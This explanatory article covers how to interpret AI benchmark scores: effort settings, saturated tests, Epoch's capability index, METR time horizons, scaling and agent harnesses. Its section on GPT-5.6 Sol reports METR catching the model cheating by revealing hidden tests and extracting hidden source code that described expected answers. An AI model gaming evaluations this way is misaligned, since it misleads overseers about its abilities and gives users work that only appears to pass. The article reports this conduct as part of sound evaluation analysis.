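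So the gap isn't good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. It does show why it's worth waiting for an outside measurement of the released model, because a customer who expected 25% would have been badly disappointed. The funding made matters worse because outsiders had only a verbal promise to rely on.

Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It published details of what OpenAI owned and could see, and it now withholds the solutions to some problems from OpenAI. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has seen than on the others, something is probably wrong.

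Epoch AI attributes some discrepancies between its benchmark results and other people's to test settings, which benchmark organisations often don't report. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and shows a range of one standard error either side of the average. Such a range contains the true value only about 68% of the time, so it isn't directly comparable to the 95% ranges that others publish.

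### Effort and cost

The table shows how much GPT-6 Astra's score on version 5 of the Intelligence Index varies with the effort level, according to Artificial Analysis.

| Effort level | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
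| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Someone who never changes the settings gets the model at medium, where it scores 52. At max it scores 57, but it uses about three times as many tokens and takes about three times as long.

More effort doesn't always improve the score, either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the testing company Vals.ai ran Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at five effort settings. The score peaked at 89.8% on high. The max setting cost much more and scored 88.4%, a drop small enough to be chance.

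The effort setting can also change which model ranks first. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra second. Mowshowitz pointed out that Fable led only at its max effort setting, and that one level lower it tied with Astra at 62.

Fable's extra points can be expensive. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's price cut announcement, so the difference must come mostly from how many tokens each model used. OpenAI compared Astra at its extra high setting with Fable at max.

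Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had selected its cost charts to look as favourable as possible, and that the most extreme one ran Fable at its max setting for no good reason. It would be fairer to compare the models at the cheapest setting where each reaches the same score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that dropping Fable 5.1 from max to extra high lowered its score from 66 to 65 and cut the cost per task from $3.76 to $2.72.

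OpenAI's advantage can remain even after such adjustments. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two models had equal scores in September, but that Astra cost about 40% as much per task. Artificial Analysis calculates this by averaging the cost per task in each benchmark, then weighting those averages the same way it weights the scores. Costs could be very different for a customer whose work is unlike those benchmarks.

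### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer separate them. On GPQA Diamond, the six models in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra all scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, and even a perfect score would be only four points higher than Astra's.

Large improvements look small when scores are already close to 100%. Suppose a new model has 2.7 times its predecessor's odds of answering each question correctly. That improvement would raise a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. Comparing errors helps a little, since going from 95% to 98% removes more than half of them. But on a short test, the errors removed may amount to only a few questions, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those.

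Benchmark organisations respond by replacing tests. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in January 2026, it dropped three tests, including a set of competition mathematics problems. It removed GPQA Diamond in September. These changes keep the index useful but also alter its rankings.

| Model | Index v4.1.1 | Index v4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
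| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 |

The first column shows scores from OpenAI's launch table for Astra, and the second shows scores from Artificial Analysis a few days later. Astra's gain over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, and Fable's lead over Astra disappeared. The models were the same, but Artificial Analysis had dropped GPQA Diamond, moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench, and added tests such as GDP.pdf and AutomationBench, on which Astra beat both other models.

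So the 0.3-point gain greatly understated how much better Astra was at some kinds of work. The new index isn't neutral either, because somebody chose its tests and their weights. Readers comparing two index scores should first check that both come from the same version of the index, and then look at which individual test scores changed.

Saturated tests can still reveal a decline and show whether the same work is getting cheaper. On ARC-AGI-1, an old set of visual puzzles, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% at 17 cents a task, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.5% at 6 cents.

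## Testing whether the gain exceeds the trend, and whether scale explains it

A score can pass all those checks and still be unremarkable, because new models nearly always beat old ones. Even setting a record is fairly routine. In Epoch AI's dated scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 13 models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven and a half weeks.

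A harder test is to predict what a model released on that date would have scored if progress had simply continued, and subtract:

gain beyond trend = actual score − (earlier score + yearly trend × years since the earlier model)

GPT-5.5 offers one test of Mollick's claim in One Useful Thing that the size of the leaps "grows each new release cycle". It scored 158.7 on the ECI, up 2.2 points from GPT-5.4, which was released seven weeks earlier. The best models have gained about 14 points a year, or about 1.9 points every seven weeks, so this gain was close to the normal pace. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, which is a larger gain than the trend predicts. (The Pro versions use more computation on each answer.) But each score is uncertain by two or three points either way, so this one release neither confirms nor refutes Mollick's impression.

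### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't show a trend over several years, because models eventually saturate it. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. No model has been tested on all of them, but many have been tested on several, so Epoch can tell which benchmarks are harder. For example, if the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder. Epoch can then compare a model tested only on the easier benchmark with one tested only on the harder one.

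The statistical model assumes that a benchmark score depends on capability in an S-shaped way:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, s, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88%, and one at 170 would score 98%. The first two ten-point gains in capability each add 38 percentage points to the score, but the last adds only ten, because scores rise more slowly on any test close to saturation.

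Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 165 is not 10% better than GPT-5. Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks before it scores a model. It re-estimates everything when new results arrive, so an old model's score can move slightly even if nobody has retested it.

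The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Some results come from developers, who may leave out bad scores, although Epoch also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Epoch leaves out tests based on Elo ratings because those ratings don't fit the index's formula. A model that excels in one field can still get a mediocre overall score. Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are a better starting point for a tester who cares about one of those fields.

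### GPT-6 Astra against the trend

GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The releases were 1.07 years apart. At 14 points a year, Astra would have scored 165, and at 15 points a year, a rate Epoch had estimated earlier, 166. Astra was therefore close to the trend, one or two points above it, with an uncertainty of about three points if its score is as uncertain as those of other recent leaders.

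Starting from one model is risky, since that model may have been unusually good or bad. A straight line through all 13 record-setters predicts 165.3 for Astra's release date, which is reassuringly similar. The choice of starting point matters much more over a few weeks:

| Starting point | Its score | Time until Astra | Astra's gain | Expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 56 weeks | 17.0 | 15.0 |
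| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12 weeks | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 8 weeks | 5.9 | 2.1 |

Astra seems to have improved almost three times as fast as the trend when measured from Sol, its immediate predecessor, but part of that gain came from closing a gap, because Sol was about two points below the trend line when it came out. Developers prefer to compare a new model with their own last one, and a weak predecessor distorts that comparison more than any other.

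In November, according to Mowshowitz, Epoch rated GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Fable on the ECI. The tie shows that neither company led, but not that either had kept pace with the trend line, which had risen to just over 168 by then. OpenAI presented the new model largely through gains over GPT-6 Astra, including nine percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. That may be a substantial improvement, but it is hard to call it faster than usual because the benchmark is too new to have a long series of earlier scores.

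The estimated trend depends heavily on its starting date. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such training gained only about 6 ECI points a year. A tester who extended that slower trend to autumn 2026 would find almost every new reasoning model far above it.

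Estimates of acceleration are even more sensitive. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen break date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic model card, records ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the break date. Progress sped up under all of these choices, but reporting only the largest ratio would be badly misleading. Testers would do better to choose the break date before they see the new model's score.

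Epoch AI examined four measures and found a clear acceleration, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Mathematics and programming dominate the evidence, so agreement between the ECI and METR's measure is weaker confirmation of a general acceleration than it looks. Neither measure can show whether models are improving at the same rate on tasks such as writing novels.

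### METR's time horizons

METR's measure uses a unit that is easier to grasp, the time a skilled person would need to do a task. METR estimates this time for each of the software and research tasks it gives AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The model itself may spend far less time on the task.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths:

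chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. The formula uses the logarithm because going from one hour to two is a much bigger change than going from 20 hours to 21.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings longer. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so β is 1.386 ÷ 3.42, or 0.405. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the predicted success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.405 × 0.73)), or about 43%.

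On this curve, the model's success rate would be only seven percentage points lower on an eight-hour task than on one of nearly five hours, but it would still fail about 29% of one-hour tasks. A horizon of almost five hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do a series of afternoon-long jobs without anyone checking the results. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at under seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable because a few faulty tasks are enough to ruin an estimate at that level.

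A model's estimated time horizon also changes when METR changes its methods. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and moved to different evaluation software. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR later corrected a modelling error, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The difference between a new model's horizon on one version and an old model's horizon on another therefore partly reflects METR's revisions.

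To compare a model's horizon with the trend, a tester multiplies an earlier model's horizon by the growth expected since its release. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Under that trend, a model released 14 months after one with a two-hour horizon should reach eight hours. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 110 days. At that pace, the same model should reach almost 30 hours. A model with a ten-hour horizon would be above the first trend but far below the second.

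Even when testers agree on the trend, one model's horizon is usually too uncertain to show firmly whether the model is ahead of it. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. Its horizon was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom. An increase that large takes over 15 months at the older pace of progress and about eight months at the faster one. METR's verdict was reasonable, but the measurement alone could also fit a model well ahead of the trend or well behind it. The trend itself is much more certain because it is estimated from many models.

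### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than it had seen from any public model in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

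METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle range extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

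How METR counts cheating can change the estimated horizon 24-fold because the success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task ten times, solves it three times without cheating, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if METR discards them, and 70% if they count as successes. With the slope calculated for Opus 4.5, those rates correspond to horizons of about 5, 20 and 85 hours. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains why the range for the middle estimate is so wide.

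METR's standard method is the best of the three for a customer, who gets nothing useful from a program that passes its tests by cheating. It measures what the model can do less well, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been harder. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest figure equals nearly seven working weeks.

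In its risk assessment, METR concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is sensible for a safety assessment, but the conclusion can't count as evidence that Sol was on trend, because METR partly assumed that it was. The ECI is a better check. It places Sol at 161.1, slightly below Claude Fable 5, which supports METR's conclusion.

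In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

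*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside attempt to measure the model, shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of benchmarks, even when the model's performance is unchanged. It looks at tasks Astra does without writing out its reasoning, so its figures aren't comparable with METR's. Astra nearly saturated the shorter tests, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and an assumed score of zero on all of them, reduced it to about 19 minutes. Dropping the tests on which the results didn't vary gave 9 minutes.

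METR does not appear to have published a horizon for either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. It warns on its page that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. To compare the autumn models with the trend, testers have to rely mainly on the ECI.

### What "scaling" can mean

A developer can improve a model by scaling any of several things, or without scaling anything, though people often credit a gain to scale.

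The original meaning concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection. A common approximation is:

pre-training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, and parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute. Gains tend to follow multiples of compute, so if a tenfold increase brings an improvement, another improvement of similar size needs a further tenfold increase, which costs ten times as much. People therefore worried about a slowdown long before there was evidence of one.

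Developers can also spend more on reinforcement learning. This was a small part of training when reasoning models first appeared, so developers could multiply it cheaply. A tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the budget, but makes the total five and a half times as large if it starts at half. *METR Time Horizons* argues on these grounds that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The argument is plausible, but the ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026.

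The model can also use more computation on each answer. Outsiders can partly see the effect because OpenAI releases some models in standard and Pro versions on the same day. On the ECI, the Pro version was ahead by 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, three points are about two and a half months of progress, but these gaps are within the margins of error. Pro versions set five of the 13 records behind the trend, so the trend partly reflects the use of more computation per question. OpenAI's standard models rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in 11 months, or 12 points a year. A tester who compares a new standard model with the last Pro model will underrate it, and will overrate a new Pro model if the comparison is with the last standard one.

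Better methods get more out of the same compute, for example through cleaner data, a more efficient design or rewards that are harder to cheat. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, argued that recent improvements had come largely without larger training runs. During 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. Bengio and his colleagues inferred that better techniques probably remained to be found, which would make a plateau less likely.

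These sources of progress also interact. A better pre-trained model may learn more from the same reinforcement learning, so there may be no sensible way to divide a gain between pre-training and reinforcement learning. A clean test would require training two models that differ only in compute, which almost nobody outside a large developer could afford.

Outsiders usually don't even know the totals. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's size. It credited the model to years of investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, a description that would fit almost any mixture of the three. Price is a poor substitute for this information. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, which could mean that it is smaller, that OpenAI runs it more efficiently, or that OpenAI accepted a lower margin to compete. The version number is an even worse guide, because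 the company's marketing staff can choose it freely.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show that version numbers are a poor guide to scale. GPT-4.5, released in February, was the company's largest model at the time. It was expensive, and many users found it only subtly better than the much cheaper GPT-4o, mostly in writing and general knowledge.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, about eight points more than the GPT-4o of three months earlier, and it was the best model without reasoning training in Epoch's table. These results don't really support some people's conclusion that scaling pre-training had stopped working. But GPT-4.5 scored lower than two reasoning models OpenAI had already released. o1 scored 142.7, and the small o3-mini, released four weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 141.5. The eight-point gain also doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4.5's larger size, since OpenAI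 may have changed the data and training methods as well.

GPT-5 followed in August. It scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch estimated that OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Pre-training a model of GPT-4.5's size was costly, and spending the money on more reinforcement learning for a smaller model seems to have been the better choice at the time. Anyone who assumed from the version numbers that GPT-5 was the larger model would have wrongly credited the gain to more training compute.

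Many people were still disappointed. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought GPT-5 underwhelming after such a long wait, and took it as a sign of diminishing returns to scaling. They had some reason to expect more, because GPT-4 had been a startling advance on what the public had used before and OpenAI had encouraged people to expect another. GPT-5 also gained only 2.9 ECI points over o3, OpenAI's best model that April, when the trend would have predicted a gain of 4.3 in the 16 weeks between them.

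The main reply was that the large gain had happened, but over several releases. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the ECI, o3 scores 147.1 and GPT-5 scores 150, so customers already had nearly nine tenths of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with o3. In August, someone who had followed every release saw a small step, while someone who had used only GPT-4o saw a rise of about 21 points, so the two could easily have disagreed about the same model.

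Measurements of the trend supported the replies. On Epoch's current scores, a straight line through the five record-setting models before GPT-5 predicts a score of 150.5 at GPT-5's release date, almost exactly its actual score. Bengio and colleagues cited a finding that the best 50% time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to only 80 minutes. METR (2025) also reported that autonomous abilities might recently have improved faster than the long-term trend.

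A sceptic could still have argued until mid-November that progress was slowing. The best ECI score had risen by just 0.3 points since GPT-5's release, when the trend predicted almost four, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. Then Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 on 18 November and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 on 11 December, which returned the best score to the trend line. A three-month lull is weak evidence of a slowdown, and Astra's eight-week jump over Sol is similarly weak evidence that progress is speeding up.

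By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. The best score had risen by almost 15 points a year since GPT-5, so the critics who expected progress in general to slow were wrong, at least over that period and on tasks that benchmarks can score. The narrower claim, that larger pre-training runs now bring smaller gains than they used to, is still open. GPT-5 fits that claim fairly well, since OpenAI got a much better model with probably less compute. Later models can't settle the question while their developers don't disclose how much compute they used.

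## Testing the model with its app and agent harness

Like scale and training methods, a better harness around the model can be a hidden cause of a higher score on tasks with many steps. In the ARC-AGI-3 results of autumn 2026, switching harnesses added far more points than moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra did.

### What a harness does during one task

On its own, a language model only receives input and produces output. It can't open a file or remember an earlier conversation. Suppose someone asks an agent to find every missed deadline in a folder of repair records and list them in a spreadsheet. The harness sends a request to the model, which replies with an action, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the action and sends back the result. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times.

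The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model can read before it replies: the user's request, standing instructions and perhaps a few files. If the instructions don't mention that deadlines run in working days, the model may get most of the dates wrong. Models also react differently to the same instructions. ARC Prize updated its prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, had a problem with the original one, according to the testing notes in its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

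The context also lists the tools the model can use. A model that can run a short program to compare dates will make fewer slips than one that has to do all the arithmetic in writing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes what Astra did in PRO-LONG, a research harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, since the people who tried the games had no code interpreter.

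When the model requests an action, the harness runs or blocks it. If the harness stops every program after 60 seconds, a correct program that needs 90 will fail. If it waits for the user to approve each step, the job may sit unfinished overnight. Looser permissions would let the agent finish, but might also let it overwrite the repair records.

The harness then returns the result, sometimes only in part. If it returns only the first 200 lines of a file and the missed deadline is on line 350, the model can't see the deadline and may report that the tenant has no complaint.

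Long tasks eventually produce more text than the model can read at once, so the harness also has to manage its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's staff reviewed its attempts and found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

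OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize later measured a large effect of the same kind with GPT-6 Astra.

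Testers can easily mistake a memory problem for a lack of ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Reading such transcripts is a good way to see where a model goes wrong, but a model that has lost its notes looks much like one that can't learn. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the harness and run the task again.

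Finally, the harness has to stop the task or start another attempt. It might stop when the model reports that it has finished, when the budget runs out, or when the work passes a check. If a model gets the spreadsheet right half the time, a harness with a reliable check and one retry would raise its success rate to 75%.

Scores also depend on how testers treat unfinished runs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts the remaining tasks as incorrect when a model doesn't produce a full set of answers. But when timeouts kept Claude Opus 4.8 from finishing ARC-AGI-2 at max effort, ARC Prize excluded the score. Both rules are defensible, but under the first, a technical fault lowers the model's score.

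Small improvements to a harness add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. It will get all 20 right 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). If a better harness catches and repairs half the mistakes, the success rate rises to 74% (0.985²⁰). A tester who saw only the two success rates could easily attribute the increase to a better model.

### Crossing two models with two harnesses

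A tester can separate the effect of the new model from that of the new harness by running both the old and new models in both harnesses, with the same tasks, effort levels and spending limits. Comparing the models in the same harness shows what the new model adds, and comparing the harnesses with the same model shows what the new harness adds. The usual mistake is to compare only the old model in the old harness with the new model in the new one, which mixes the two gains together. Launch-day comparisons often do this because developers tend to update their apps and models at the same time.

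The new model's lead may differ between the two harnesses, in which case the tester should report both leads rather than a single figure. Establishing such a difference takes more data than establishing a lead, because the difference depends on four averages rather than two. For the same precision, a tester needs about twice as many runs of each combination of model and harness. Twenty tasks, run three times in each of the four combinations, already make 240 runs.

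ARC Prize's results for the two GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 fit this design. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on whether it completes the levels and how many actions it needs compared with people. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, using features that the model's developer built.

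| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100%, $4,100 | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 | 43.3 points |
| Astra's lead | 15.4 points | 1.8 points | |

ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the 100% on the foundation's own site. The other figures come from its announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduced.

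Sol scores close to Astra once both have a decent memory, but Astra may still be as far ahead as before, because it had only 29.7 points left to gain and gained all of them. A rough calculation with odds shows how much this ceiling matters. In the Standard harness, Astra's odds (its score divided by the points it missed) are 1.9 times Sol's. If Astra kept the same advantage in the adapter, where Sol scores 98.2%, it would score about 99.1%, a lead of only 0.9 points. The actual lead was 1.8 points. Only a harder set of games could show whether Astra is still as far ahead.

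The effort levels don't quite match either. In the adapter, ARC Prize compared Astra at max with Sol at high. Its announcement doesn't give the effort levels for the Standard scores. A difference in effort probably matters little in the adapter, where GPT-6 Astra had scored over 96% at every setting, but could matter a good deal in the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra gained 7.9 points between high and max. If the two Standard scores also came from Astra at max and Sol at high, effort could explain about half of Astra's 15.4-point lead.

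The cost differences are easier to interpret because costs have no ceiling. The adapter cut Astra's cost by 83% and Sol's by 73%. Sol in the adapter scored 28 points higher than Astra in the Standard harness, at about a sixteenth of the cost. For tasks like these games, choosing the right harness would matter more than choosing the more expensive model.

Costs can also show progress that is barely visible in the adapter scores. GPT-6 Astra had scored 98.6% in the adapter at max effort, for $17,332. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 1.4 points higher but cost less than a quarter as much. Part of the saving came from OpenAI's price cuts of 20% for ordinary input and output and 60% for cached input, which is text that the model has already processed in an earlier request. But even if the whole bill had been for cached input, the cuts would have reduced it only to about $6,900. The rest of the saving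 must have come from using fewer tokens, which is a real improvement, provided that ARC Prize hadn't changed the adapter in the meantime.

In the Standard harness, the bill fell by only about 7%, less than any of the price cuts. If both runs were at max effort, the newer model must have used more tokens, or more of the expensive kind. Its efficiency gain therefore seems to depend on the harness, which a tester who used only one harness would have missed.

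### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score

These two harnesses had already caused a public argument in September. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize measured that score itself, but in the Provider Adapter. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%. ARC Prize published the results at six effort levels, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

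| Effort level | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels, max for the 62.7% and high for the 99.9%. The adapter adds 35.9 points when both harnesses run at max, and 45.1 when both run at high. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter than it did at max effort in the Standard harness. Runs with more effort cost less in total, presumably because a model that reasons too little before each move needs more moves. The Standard harness score's drop from 35.2% at no effort to 17.5% at low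 is harder to explain, and is a good reason not to read much into small differences in this table.

With the adapter, Astra was also about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, misleadingly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two models were tested in different harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where the new model scored 62.7%. That is still a large gain over a model released eight weeks earlier.

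TNW's headline goes too far the other way. In July, OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory that the adapter gave Astra, and Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the semi-private ones it uses for official scores. Astra reached 99.9% with the adapter, about 60 points more than Sol and 37 points more than Astra without the adapter, so that result required both the better model and the better memory.

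Executives made much larger claims. At a launch news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on this as about the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as posting that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more AI chips were about to come online. Nvidia sells those chips, so he had a commercial reason to be excited.

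ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the test would not prove that a model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while much of the real world doesn't. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra had not done.

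Comparisons with people also need care. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but this was with the adapter at max effort. The foundation also reports that humans can solve every game, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

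ARC Prize designed the adapter to let each model use its own developer's memory features, and documents both harnesses in an open repository. Live Science's description of the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers couldn't use is misleading at best. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed headline scores of 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The test's headline scores could then do little to separate the best models, whatever the merits of OpenAI's claim in September.

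### Which harness is fairer

The case for a common harness is that if every model gets the same instructions, tools and memory, those things can't explain why one scores higher. Developers' own figures lack this advantage. When ARC Prize began verifying scores, it pointed out that self-reported results often differ in their data and prompts, which rules out a direct comparison. With a plain harness, testers can also see weaknesses that a good one would hide, such as a model's inability to decide what is worth writing down.

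But the same harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, so a harness that discards it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. A rival model that writes more of its thinking into its visible notes would lose less. The measured gap between the two would then partly reflect the harness, which a common harness is supposed to prevent.

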